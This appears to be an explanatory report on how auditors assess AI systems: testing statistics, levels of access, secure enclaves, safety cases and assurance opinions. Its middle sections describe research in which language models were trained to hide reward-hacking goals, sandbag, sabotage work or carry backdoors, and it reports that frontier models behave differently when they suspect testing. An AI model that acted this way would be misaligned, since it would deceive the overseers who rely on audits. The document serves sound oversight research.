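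Specialists in software reliability have long accepted this limit. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for systems at its most demanding safety level, but a different part of the standard says that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

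Testing from the outside can answer much of what a hospital wants to know. For example, a few hundred sepsis cases are enough to check a claim that the sepsis model misses fewer than 30% of cases. Claims that a system will almost never do something disastrous are harder to test, and a report of "no failures found" means little without the number of tests.

### A bias ratio that settles nothing

A recruitment tool that puts forward 60 of 200 men and 45 of 200 women has selection rates of 30% and 22.5%, a ratio of 0.75. A rule of thumb in US employment practice treats a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as a sign of possible discrimination, so the tool appears to fall short. The bias audits that New York City requires of hiring tools report ratios of this kind.

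The auditor still has to ask how far chance could have moved the result. Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) is here

√(1/45 − 1/200 + 1/60 − 1/200) ≈ 0.17

Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the logarithm of 0.75, and converting back, gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.54 to 1.05. At the lower end, women are little more than half as likely as men to succeed, while at the upper end the tool slightly favours them. Since 0.8 is well inside the interval, the audit results are not enough to show whether the tool meets the four-fifths threshold.

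A regulator could decide that only the observed ratio counts, in which case the tool fails, but chance would then decide many of the outcomes. In samples of 200 men and 200 women, a tool that selected 30% of each on average would produce a ratio below 0.8, in either direction, in roughly one audit out of seven. A tool with a real disparity can also produce a ratio above 0.8 by chance.

More data would help, but if the selection rates stayed at 30% and 22.5%, the auditor would need about 5,300 people in each group before the interval excluded 0.8. Few employers have that many applicants for one kind of job. Auditors can pool records from several employers, but the result is then an average across them, and one employer may be using the tool in a way that produces a much larger gap.

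### How the inference breaks

These calculations assume that the test cases are a random sample of future use, that they are independent of each other, and that nothing relevant changes after testing. Any of these assumptions can fail in practice, and the formula will still produce a reassuring number.

Results in a large test set are often not independent. If the sepsis model scores the same 50 patients every hour for 20 hours, the auditor has 1,000 scores from only 50 patients, and a model that misreads a patient at noon will probably misread the same patient at one o'clock. Dividing 3 by 1,000 would therefore greatly overstate the evidence. AISI's HiBayES, a statistical framework for evaluating language models, addresses results that are grouped in this way.

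A large sample can also come from the wrong place, as with the eye-disease model that could not grade many of the images from a Thai hospital. Conditions also change over time. Butler and Finelli assume a constant failure probability, and note that if it varied, testers would have to estimate it for each point in time, which would take even more testing. A hospital that replaces its blood-test equipment after the audit may change the model's inputs without changing the model.

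Updating a model also limits what earlier tests can establish. Once a supplier repairs a fault, those tests apply to the previous version, although many of the results may carry over. OpenAI says of its own evidence that what justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

The auditor may also have tested something other than what the hospital uses. The supplier might provide a special version for the test, or the hospital might choose a different alarm setting. With black-box access alone, an auditor can't see which model is behind the interface. The auditor can partly check for this by saving some of the test inputs, submitting them later to the live system and comparing the outputs. If the outputs differ, something has changed, but even if they all match, the systems could still differ on other inputs.

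The most capable AI models, called frontier models, often suspect they are being tested, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, its results are not reliable evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, however many cases the auditor runs. The results can make the model look better or worse than it is in ordinary use. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is looking for and was surprised to find that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. A test of this kind may therefore still rank models correctly when its failure rates are wrong, so an auditor should trust the ranking more than the rates.

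To make tests less recognisable, OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue them from the same point. Testing agents this way requires another language model to simulate the responses of the software they use, and inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that the situation is artificial.

### Testing the finished application

Hospitals usually use a language model as part of an application that also includes the hospital's own documents, written instructions, a search system and filters. Any of these parts can fail, so a good test score for the model alone is only a small part of the evidence a hospital needs to judge the application.

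Singapore has run the largest test of whole applications described here. In February 2025 its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the AI Verify Foundation, IMDA's non-profit subsidiary, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes how the organisers matched 17 organisations deploying generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places, and worked in ten industries, including banking and healthcare. Twelve of the applications were for internal users and five for outside users, and in most cases a person remained involved in the application's work.

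To keep the exercise close to real use, the organisers accepted only applications that were live or intended to go live, not proofs of concept. Testers examined the application instead of only its underlying model, and ran technical tests instead of checking whether the company had followed its procedures. According to AI Verify Foundation, the tester also had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application.

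Deciding what to test was itself difficult. Most deployers cared about accuracy, robustness, rules specific to their use, and harmful content. Ready-made test sets were little help, and testers rarely used them except to check for harmful content in applications open to outside users. They usually built tests for the particular use, and many added adversarial attacks or simulations of unusual situations.

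To grade the answers, the testers relied mainly on human reviewers and on other language models acting as judges. A judge model can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but it makes mistakes, so the foundation recommends designing it carefully and calibrating it against human graders. If the judge wrongly passes one bad answer in ten, a clean run of 1,000 tests no longer supports the 0.3% bound calculated above, because some of the passes may be failures that the judge missed. Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB) reports that the organisers concluded that testing needed human experts at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results.

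The pilot is good evidence of how testing firms work and what obstacles they face, but much weaker evidence that their results are right. In AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?*, participants ask for standards under which two testers examining the same system would reach the same outcome. The pilot could not measure how often testers already do so, because the organisers paired deployers with testers instead of having several firms test one application independently.

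Participants also reported that testing outputs alone may not be enough, and recommended checking the intermediate steps inside an application. If a hospital chatbot gives the wrong dose, a tester who sees only the answer can't tell whether the search system retrieved the wrong guideline or the model misread the right one. Such checks require more than black-box access, and the foundation considers them necessary for agents.

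Two initiatives followed the pilot. The Starter Kit is a set of voluntary guidelines for testing applications. When it was launched for consultation, it covered four risks: hallucination (false statements presented as fact), undesirable content, disclosure of private data, and vulnerability to deliberate attack. The Global AI Assurance Sandbox opened in July 2025 and continues to connect companies with specialist testers. According to *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), its aims include informing testing standards and helping the assurance market grow.

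The British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body, now sells a test of the same general kind, which it announced in October 2026. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* independently tests a company's adapted model against "defined, measurable criteria". Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that the testers can measure the correctness, factual consistency, contextual relevance and toxicity of answers, and the quality of the application's summaries. They test the finished application, so the results include the effects of the company's own data, instructions, search system and filters.

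An answer can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, if a hospital chatbot accurately repeats an out-of-date guideline, its answer is consistent with its source but wrong. A customer therefore needs a separate result for each measure, along with the number of questions and how the testers chose them. BSI gives customers an evaluation of the results, with strengths and areas for improvement. It uses a different scheme to assess how a company manages a product's risks, so a good performance result is not evidence of good risk management.

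BSI has also assessed facial recognition, awarding its AI Performance Mark of Trust to Corsight, a company whose customers include police forces. Biometric Update's *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body* reports that the assessors used controlled datasets, checked for bias, tested the system on degraded data and reviewed how the company governs it. The article includes no error rates. Before relying on the mark, a police force would need to know how often the system matched the wrong person, which groups this happened in, and how many faces the assessors tested it on.

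## What does deeper access add?

Better black-box tests could give the police force the error rates it needs, but they could not show whether the supplier had trained its system on the faces the assessors used, or whether its engineers already knew that the system failed on certain groups. An auditor needs information that suppliers normally keep to themselves to find that out.

The UK government's roadmap lists five kinds of information that an assurance provider may need:

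- the requirements that set the boundaries of what the system does and how people use it
- inputs, such as training data, and outputs, such as answers to queries
- the algorithm that generates the model, and the model's parameters
- arrangements for monitoring the system and for updating or repairing it
- documents on how the company manages and governs the system

Only the third item requires looking inside the model. Some assurance services need only the relevant documents, while others need full white-box access.

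### The access ladder

Suppose an auditor is examining a hospital chatbot that advises nurses on drug doses. Each kind of access in the table lets the auditor answer a question that the kinds above it leave unanswered.

| Access | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Documents | Which drugs and patients does the supplier say the chatbot is for? |
| Inputs and outputs | How often does it give the right dose? |
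| Outputs with probabilities | How likely is a wrong dose that it has not yet given? |
| Fine-tuning | Has the supplier removed a harmful ability or only covered it up? |
| Parameters and internal computations | Does the model pick up which dose the nurse hopes to hear? |
| Training data, logs and staff interviews | Did the supplier train the model on the test questions, and which faults did its staff already know about? |

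Access to a language model's probabilities lets an auditor calculate how often it will give a rare answer, such as a wrong dose. The model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and then choosing one, so the auditor can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in the wrong answer. If that answer is five tokens long and each token has a 10% probability given the ones before it, the chatbot will give the answer once in 100,000 times on average. An auditor who saw only the text would have to keep asking the question, and would need about 300,000 tests without a wrong answer to show that the rate was below that level. However, multiplying the probabilities covers only one exact wording in reply to one exact question, and there may be many other ways to phrase the same wrong dose.

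Developers often train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a black-box tester then sees only refusals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) cites experiments in which fine-tuning a model (training it a little further) on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid such safety measures. This matters most if customers can fine-tune the model themselves or if someone might steal it. An auditor can fine-tune a model without holding a copy of it if the company's interface allows this.

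With access to a network's internals, an auditor can train a probe, a simple program that tries to read a particular fact from the network's internal activity. Casper and colleagues suggest using one on a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. If no probe can detect whether the user is conservative or liberal, the chatbot is probably not adjusting its answers to suit. Without this access, an auditor could only look for signs of pandering in the chatbot's answers. But a failed probe is not conclusive, because a better one might succeed.

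The ladder is a simplification, since an auditor could have every parameter of the chatbot and still not know what the supplier trained it on. Casper and colleagues therefore put access to training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. An auditor can use this information to decide where to look. For example, if the developers got training examples from an unrepresentative group of people, the auditor knows which biases to test for first. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked. An embedded assessor, with employee-like access to the company, may also be able to ask staff what went wrong during development.

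### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they choose those that seem relevant and miss failures that depend on unusual ones. One example is a backdoor, a behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Testers also cannot examine the parts of an application separately. If a filter blocks a chatbot's dangerous answers, they cannot find out what the model would do without it. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

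With white-box access, an auditor can calculate gradients, which show how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use them to search for failures instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed with gradients. The attackers could not see inside those models, so they developed the attacks on open models and found that they also worked on the closed ones. This is good evidence for white-box methods, but it also means that outsiders can get some of the benefit without the company's cooperation.

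*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Querying a system produces concrete evidence about that particular system, works whatever is inside it, and exposes the company to less risk than deeper access would. Casper and colleagues could accept all of this, since a hospital needs to know how often the chatbot is right whatever else the auditor examines. The remaining dispute is about when an auditor needs deeper access.

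A bigger difficulty for Casper and colleagues is that access to a model's parameters does not explain its outputs. Even the sepsis model's own engineers cannot explain its scores. They concede that methods for reading a network's internals are imperfect, and call deeper access "necessary but not sufficient" for rigour. The practical question is whether auditors with deeper access find more faults, which researchers have begun to measure.

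### Planting faults for auditors to find

In an auditing game, one group of researchers plants a fault in a model and another group, who do not know what the fault is, tries to find it. Several recent games build on one that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, in which a model seeks a high score from whatever grades it instead of doing the task as intended. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found the objective.

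So auditors can sometimes uncover an objective that a model's developers have trained it to hide. But an exercise with one model and four teams is too little evidence to show which tools or kinds of access help auditors succeed, and it cannot be repeated with people who already know the answer.

AI agents can replay the game as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the model from the 2025 game, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning, which supports Casper and colleagues' argument. However, Anthropic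 had also used this game to develop the agent, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

*AuditBench* is a much larger test, and its results favour black-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained it not to disclose the behaviour. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, ending each attempt with ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts.

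The three most useful additions all worked without access to the internals:

- Text completion makes the model continue a piece of raw text outside the chat format. Success rose to 58.0%.
- User sampling makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Success rose to 53.2%.
- Prefilling lets the agent write the opening words of the model's answer. Success rose to 51.6%.

These tools outperformed chat only when a second AI model supplied each of them with a varied set of prompts. They also require control over the raw text that the model being audited receives, which an ordinary chat window does not offer. A company can therefore give an auditor far more useful black-box access than its customers have, without revealing the model's parameters.

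White-box tools helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models with stronger training against disclosure, the tools did slightly worse than chat alone. One tool, which altered a model's internal activity to make its answers more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the altered models' answers often described faults the models did not have and the agent wasted time investigating them.

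The agent also failed to interpret good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the answers to the test cases into its code. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into features people can label, picked out features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Despite this strong clue, the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. The same tool helped more on a model that argued against AI regulation. Out of 16 attempts, it raised the number of successes from one to eight, while prefilling, with its supply of varied prompts, succeeded in 15.

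These results weaken the claim that white-box access automatically improves an audit, but they do not show that such access is useless. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might make better use of the same tools. Haiku also did not try fine-tuning the models, which proved valuable in another game.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. Their auditors received five models, two of which were sandbagging. After 160 person-hours with prompts, transcripts and probes, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three normal models. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could fine-tune the models. This time they caught the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two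 of the five models correctly.

A single correct demonstration from the test was enough to bring out the full ability of both sandbaggers, but fine-tuning also improved some of the normal models, so a rise in score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. This matters a great deal to an auditor who has to report whether a model is sandbagging, but hardly at all to one who only wants to know what the model can do, because fine-tuning reveals the ability whatever the reason for its absence. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models that sandbag without being trained to by researchers may be harder to bring up to full performance.

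How well someone reads the evidence can matter as much as access to it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to conceal the sabotage, and mixed them with two normal versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of test conversations, but its summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the saboteurs. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in the company's real audits, then read some of the highest-scoring transcripts and classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent had flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts but left those flags out when it summarised thousands of transcripts.

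Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose what access they had and what methods they used. Otherwise, a hospital that reads "no hidden faults found" cannot tell whether the auditor spent an afternoon testing the model through chat or a month examining its training data.

### Why companies refuse access

Companies have strong reasons to limit auditors' access unless a law requires it, as some EU rules do. They worry that an auditor will leak their trade secrets, or that someone will steal the model and misuse it. Training data may include patients' records, which a supplier cannot simply hand over. Casper and colleagues also suggest less respectable motives, since deeper access could expose poor performance or careless risk management and so damage a company's reputation or make it legally liable.

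Auditors sometimes lack access for practical reasons. According to the UK government, firms may not know which information an auditor needs, and so fear sharing too much, or they may never have kept the records in a usable form. The government has asked a consortium to map what information each type of assurance service requires.

Companies can also withdraw access they used to give. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic and AISI had previously worked together.

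Other industries protect secrets during inspections. Financial auditors sign confidentiality agreements, and the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. An auditor of AI systems could likewise work on the company's premises, or use an interface that runs the auditor's analyses while the parameters stay on the company's servers. The interface must be designed carefully, because an outsider could reconstruct the parameters from some internal measurements. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise it. An auditor who relies on a summary has to trust whoever built and ran the system that wrote it.

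None of these arrangements protects the auditor's own secrets, such as unpublished test questions.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave protects both sides' secrets. It is a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the owner of the machine should not be able to read what is inside. AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried one out in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

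1. Anthropic puts its model on its own server and AISI puts its test questions on another. Each also provides a made-up version with the same format.
2. A researcher writes the test using only the made-up versions, and submits the code with rules about who may see the results.
3. Both organisations read the code, check the enclave and sign their approval.
4. The model and the questions travel to the enclave through an encrypted channel, and the approved code runs.
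5. The authorised people receive the results. The enclave shuts down and erases everything else.

The organisations use attestation to check the enclave in step 3. The chip uses a secret key built into its hardware to sign a record of all the software it is running, and a separate service verifies the signature. If anyone has altered the software, the record will not match what the organisations approved.

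The process took 28 minutes. The transfer and computation took 71 seconds, and people spent most of the rest agreeing on what to run. The pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's model, and five rows from a public biology dataset in place of AISI's confidential questions. It therefore showed that two organisations could agree on a test, but not that they would trust an enclave with anything valuable.

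In August 2026, Google allowed outside testers to evaluate a proprietary Gemini model with confidential questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the tests, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, used unreleased questions from MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. The testers could not see the model's parameters, and Google could not see the questions or the answers.

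Google's 2024 pilot made a black-box test more private but did not give the testers deeper access, since the model only answered questions. An enclave could in principle run code that examines a model's internals, if the company approved that code, but this was left for later work. Keeping the test secret also means the company cannot examine or dispute a failed answer unless the tester chooses to share it.

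Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever runs the attestation service, which in the 2024 pilot meant NVIDIA and Microsoft. Earlier enclaves had security flaws, including some that let attackers infer secrets from side effects of a computation, such as its timing. Trask and colleagues warn that large models spread across many chips may leak information in similar ways. The company's reviewers also have to catch any test code that would hide model parameters in the results.

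### Proving which test ran on which model

An enclave can also help people who took no part in the audit. A hospital that reads an audit report is even less likely than a black-box auditor to notice that the supplier used a special version of the model for the test. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a public record that would let both of them check for this. The auditor and the supplier load the model, the test code and the questions into an enclave, which runs the test and produces a signed statement of what ran and the result. The statement goes into a public registry. A prototype ran typical benchmarks on Llama 3.1.

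Such a statement can identify a model by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's file that changes if even one parameter changes. A hospital could then check whether the sepsis model on its wards has the same fingerprint as the one in the registry. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers, those servers also need hardware that can attest to what is running. Otherwise, the hospital has to trust the supplier's claim that the two models are the same.

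The signature proves only that the test took place. A test on 50 easy patients would get as valid a signature as a better test on 10,000 representative ones. A supplier could also test 20 versions of its model privately and register only the best result, so the registry would need to require suppliers to announce each test before they run it.

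## How does an auditor turn partial evidence into an opinion?

A signed test result is one piece of evidence about the sepsis model. The auditor may also have the supplier's design documents, interviews with its engineers and the hospital's nurses, and a check of how the supplier controls updates. None of these is enough alone, because the test covers past patients, the supplier wrote the documents, people forget things in interviews, and a supplier that controls updates carefully can still build a bad model.

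The evidence is most useful when the auditor uses one piece to check another. Suppose the documents list orders for blood cultures, a laboratory test for bacteria, among the model's inputs. A nurse then mentions that doctors order a culture as soon as they suspect sepsis. This suggests that the model may be raising the alarm about patients who doctors already suspect have sepsis. The auditor can go back to the records from testing the model and count how many alarms came before anyone ordered a culture. The auditor would not have known to make this count from the test results alone.

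International assurance standards for accountants distinguish the quantity of evidence (sufficiency) from its quality (appropriateness). Another 10,000 patient records would add quantity, but they would not help with the blood culture problem if the auditor counted the alarms the same way. Agreement between two pieces of evidence also means less if both come from the same person, such as an engineer who wrote the documents and then gives the interview.

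### A small safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The supplier or operator usually writes it, and the auditor looks for flaws in it. A very short one for the hospital might start from the top claim that version 3.2 of the sepsis model, with its alarm set at 60%, is safe enough to use on adult general wards alongside the nurses' existing checks. Four sub-claims support it.

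| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model gives useful early warning, catching at least 70% of cases six hours before diagnosis with no more than eight alarms for each | In a test on 10,000 records from hospitals that supplied no training data, it caught 160 of 200 cases and raised 1,140 alarms |
| Nurses respond to alarms in time and keep up their existing checks | Observation on two wards, alarm logs and interviews |
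| The hospital runs the version that the auditor tested, on the same kind of data | Matching digital fingerprints, and a comparison of patients' records with the data that reached the model |
| Someone will notice if the model gets worse, and can switch it off | A monitoring plan, a named doctor with the authority to act, and the record of a rehearsal |

For the argument to hold, the hospital's patients must also resemble those in the test, the clinicians who reviewed the test records must have identified sepsis correctly, and the harm from unnecessary antibiotics given after false alarms must not outweigh the benefit. The auditor should list these assumptions so that the hospital can check any it doubts.

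The model's use of blood culture orders could defeat the whole case. Suppose the auditor recounts and finds that the model raised the alarm before anyone had ordered a culture in only 50 of the 160 cases. All the evidence in the table would still be accurate, because doctors often suspect sepsis hours before they confirm it. But the model would have given new warning in only 25% of all sepsis cases, with about 23 alarms for each one. The first sub-claim would fail because the warnings are rarely useful, and the top claim would fail with it. The supplier would have to retrain the model without the culture orders, and the auditor would have to test the new version.

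### What the auditor can conclude

Accountants already have terms for how sure an auditor is, set out in the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). This international standard covers assurance on matters other than past financial results, which could include a supplier's claims about a model. It defines engagement risk as the risk that the auditor reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated, meaning wrong enough to matter to its users.

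For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces this risk to an acceptably low level and states a positive opinion, for example that the model meets the 70% claim. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only that nothing has come to light to suggest the claim is wrong. The risk never falls to zero, so assurance is never absolute, as ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance* points out. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes its own scale of four AI Assurance Levels for the most capable models.

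Limited assurance is weaker for an opaque model than for a set of accounts. An accountant may notice an odd payment while reading a ledger, but nobody notices a fault in a neural network by reading its parameters. The faults an auditor finds depend almost entirely on which tests the auditor chose to run, so a hospital needs to see the list of tests before it relies on the conclusion.

Who tests the model also matters. In what the IAASB calls an attestation engagement, the supplier tests the model and the auditor checks the supplier's result. In a direct engagement, the auditor tests the model and so controls which patients are in the test.

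The level of assurance indicates how thoroughly the auditor checked. The auditor also has to report the result, and accountants use three kinds of conclusion when they cannot confirm the claim without reservation.

| Conclusion | When accountants use it | Example for the sepsis model |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | The claim holds except for a significant but contained error or gap in the evidence | The model meets the claim, except that the auditor had too few records of dialysis patients to judge it for them |
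| Adverse | The claim is wrong in a way that affects the whole of it | The model caught only 90 of the 200 cases |
| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence, and the gap could affect the whole claim | The supplier will not reveal its training data, so the auditor cannot tell whether the model had already seen the test cases |

If the auditor cannot obtain the planned level of assurance and a qualified conclusion would not be enough, the IAASB requires the auditor to disclaim a conclusion or, where the law allows, withdraw. The Accountant reports that the IAASB has published sample reports with all three kinds of conclusion for ISSA 5000, its standard on sustainability reporting. Auditors of AI could adapt these sample reports.

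An auditor who cannot explain a model may still be able to give an opinion on the 70% claim, because test results are the right kind of evidence for it. If the supplier instead claimed that the model responds only to signs of infection and never to accidental patterns in the training data, tests and probes might refute the claim but could not give reasonable assurance that it is true. The auditor would have to disclaim an opinion, but the supplier could get a clean report by dropping the claim. A clean opinion on a narrow claim may therefore be less useful to the hospital than a qualified opinion on a broad one.

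### A precedent from nuclear safety

Operators of UK nuclear sites already rely on some equipment they cannot fully inspect, including smart devices, which are components such as sensors or relays with a small built-in computer. Operators buy these devices off the shelf, and much of the evidence they need is the manufacturer's commercial secret. Inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judge whether an operator has justified using a device. Their current guidance is *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), which is due for its next major review in December 2026.

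The operator's case has two parts, which the guidance calls legs:

- Production excellence: the operator shows that the manufacturer specified, designed and tested the device well, usually by comparing its work with the safety standard IEC 61508.
- Independent confidence building: a team independent of the supplier examines the finished product, if possible with different methods from the manufacturer's.

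Strong evidence for one leg can reduce the evidence the operator needs for the other, but both must be sound. The operator must address any gap in the manufacturer's process. For example, staff CVs and qualifications might make up for the lack of a formal staff development programme. If the independent team finds many faults, the operator must have them corrected, look back through the production process for similar errors, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to show that the corrected device is safe. The same rule would suit AI, since an auditor who finds several errors in a supplier's test results has reason to doubt the rest.

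How much access the operator needs to a device's source code depends on how critical the device is to safety. For class 3, the least critical safety class, ONR may accept a device without seeing its source code if the operator does a wide range of other checks, such as extra testing. For class 2, statistical testing may be appropriate if every reasonable attempt to get the code has failed. For class 1, the guidance's example includes both code analysis and statistical testing.

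ONR also limits how reliable an operator can claim a system to be. Without a robust justification, the operator should generally claim no better than about three failures in every ten occasions when the system has to act. For a single computer-based safety system, ONR thinks the best claim anyone can currently justify is one failure in 10,000 such occasions.

The checking can involve many organisations. At Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station under construction in Somerset, the designer audited the production assessment for a class 1 device, the site's licensee oversaw the audit, and inspectors watched by video link (ONR, 2021). The inspectors were judging the arrangements for checking such devices, since the device itself was the licensee's responsibility. Even with this system, qualifying off-the-shelf devices is still a challenge for the UK's nuclear licensees, according to *COTS computer-based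 devices* (Rousse, 2025).

Smart devices are an imperfect comparison for AI. The regulator can accept a device whose program the operator has never read, but the manufacturer can read that program, trace a fault to a particular line and correct it. Nobody can do this with the sepsis model. Smart devices also do a limited range of things, which makes them easier to test.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy wrote for the regulator, explains why both legs are weaker for learned models. Good practice prevents faults in conventional software because developers check each stage against the previous one. In a learned model, the training data largely take the place of a detailed specification, and nobody can trace a requirement to the parameters that meet it. AI methods also change so quickly that any agreed good practice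 may soon be out of date.

The independent leg has a different problem. A team can show that the software running a neural network will not crash, but it often has to test the network's learned behaviour as a black box. A simple pressure switch that works at 100 and 110 units will probably work at 105, but a neural network may read two similar patient records correctly and misread a third that falls between them, so a tester can infer much less from each result.

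Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software. An operator might still justify using one if it reduced more risk than it added, especially with conventional monitors around it. Adelard's companion report, *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), suggests that the regulator consider replacing the two legs with a more detailed structure of claims, arguments and evidence, much like the hospital's safety case. It recommends starting with low-risk uses. The regulator has since finished a seven-month trial of how to assure two uses of AI that interprets images or video (ONR, 2026).

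The most useful lesson for the hospital is to give the model a role that suits the evidence. If nurses keep up their own checks, a missed alarm leaves the patient no worse off than before the hospital bought the model. That no longer holds if nurses start treating the absence of an alarm as a sign that a patient is well, so the safety case needs evidence about whether they keep up their checks.

### Trying out a review of the process

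A good development process proves less about an AI model than about a pressure switch, but an auditor still needs to know whether the supplier had one. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, describe a prototype procedure for finding out, which they developed at Carnegie Mellon University. It has four parts:

- a responsibility matrix, which sets out how far leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and affected communities should be involved at each stage
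- an interview protocol, with questions for each of these groups
- a maturity matrix, which rates the process and the outcome at each stage as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading
- a report template, which includes recommendations for improvement

Rating process and outcome separately makes sense because a team may plan carefully how a tool will fit into people's work and still produce something worse than the old method. The assessor then gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest, like an accountant's disclaimer of opinion, is for inadequate access. The other three are for systems that fall short of baseline expectations, meet them, or follow best practice.

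Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents, which a large private firm had already withdrawn. They interviewed four people at the firm. The other, still in testing, was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed seven people involved with it.

The interviews revealed problems that a performance test would have missed. A leader on the tagging project said the business had been eager to show it was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the project was technically feasible. One of the tool's designers described it as "something that no one was asking for". A user of the housing tool wanted to know what effect it had on people afterwards but had no way to find out. Both projects had lost knowledge as staff left, which is a reason to interview people early.

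This is a very small trial. The researchers collected no data, performance results or documents from either system, so they tested the interviews much more thoroughly than the assessment of outcomes. They applied their own procedure, revised it after the first case, and did not compare it with any other method. The six experts they interviewed after a ten-minute presentation were mostly positive, although one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance. The researchers count anyone outside the team that builds and deploys the system as a third party, which is looser than most definitions. PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsors the university centre that funded the work. The trial shows that structured interviews can uncover useful facts about a project, but it does not show that two assessors would give the same system the same grade.

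### Why sound parts can make an unsound system

An auditor could approve the sepsis model, the hospital's record system and the nurses' training, and patients could still get poor care from the combination. Suppose the record system delivers complete data for 95% of patients, the model catches 80% of sepsis cases when the data are complete, and nurses act in time on 90% of correct alarms. If these steps are independent, the whole system helps

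0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 68%

of patients with sepsis, although the model alone comfortably passed its 70% target. The steps are probably not independent, either. A nurse who has answered six false alarms may be slower to answer the seventh.

A system can also fail when none of its parts has a fault. Lactate, a chemical in the blood, often rises in severe sepsis. If the laboratory switched from reporting it in millimoles per litre to milligrams per decilitre, a normal result of 1 would reach the model as 9, which in the old units would indicate an emergency. The model would raise a false alarm even though the laboratory's figure was correct and the model was working as it did in the test.

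Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, take their main warning from aviation. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had updated the control software without adequately reviewing how it worked with the rest of the aircraft, and pilots had not been trained to counter its errors. Aviation has had dedicated audits of system integration since the 1960s, and the review looks for an equivalent in AI.

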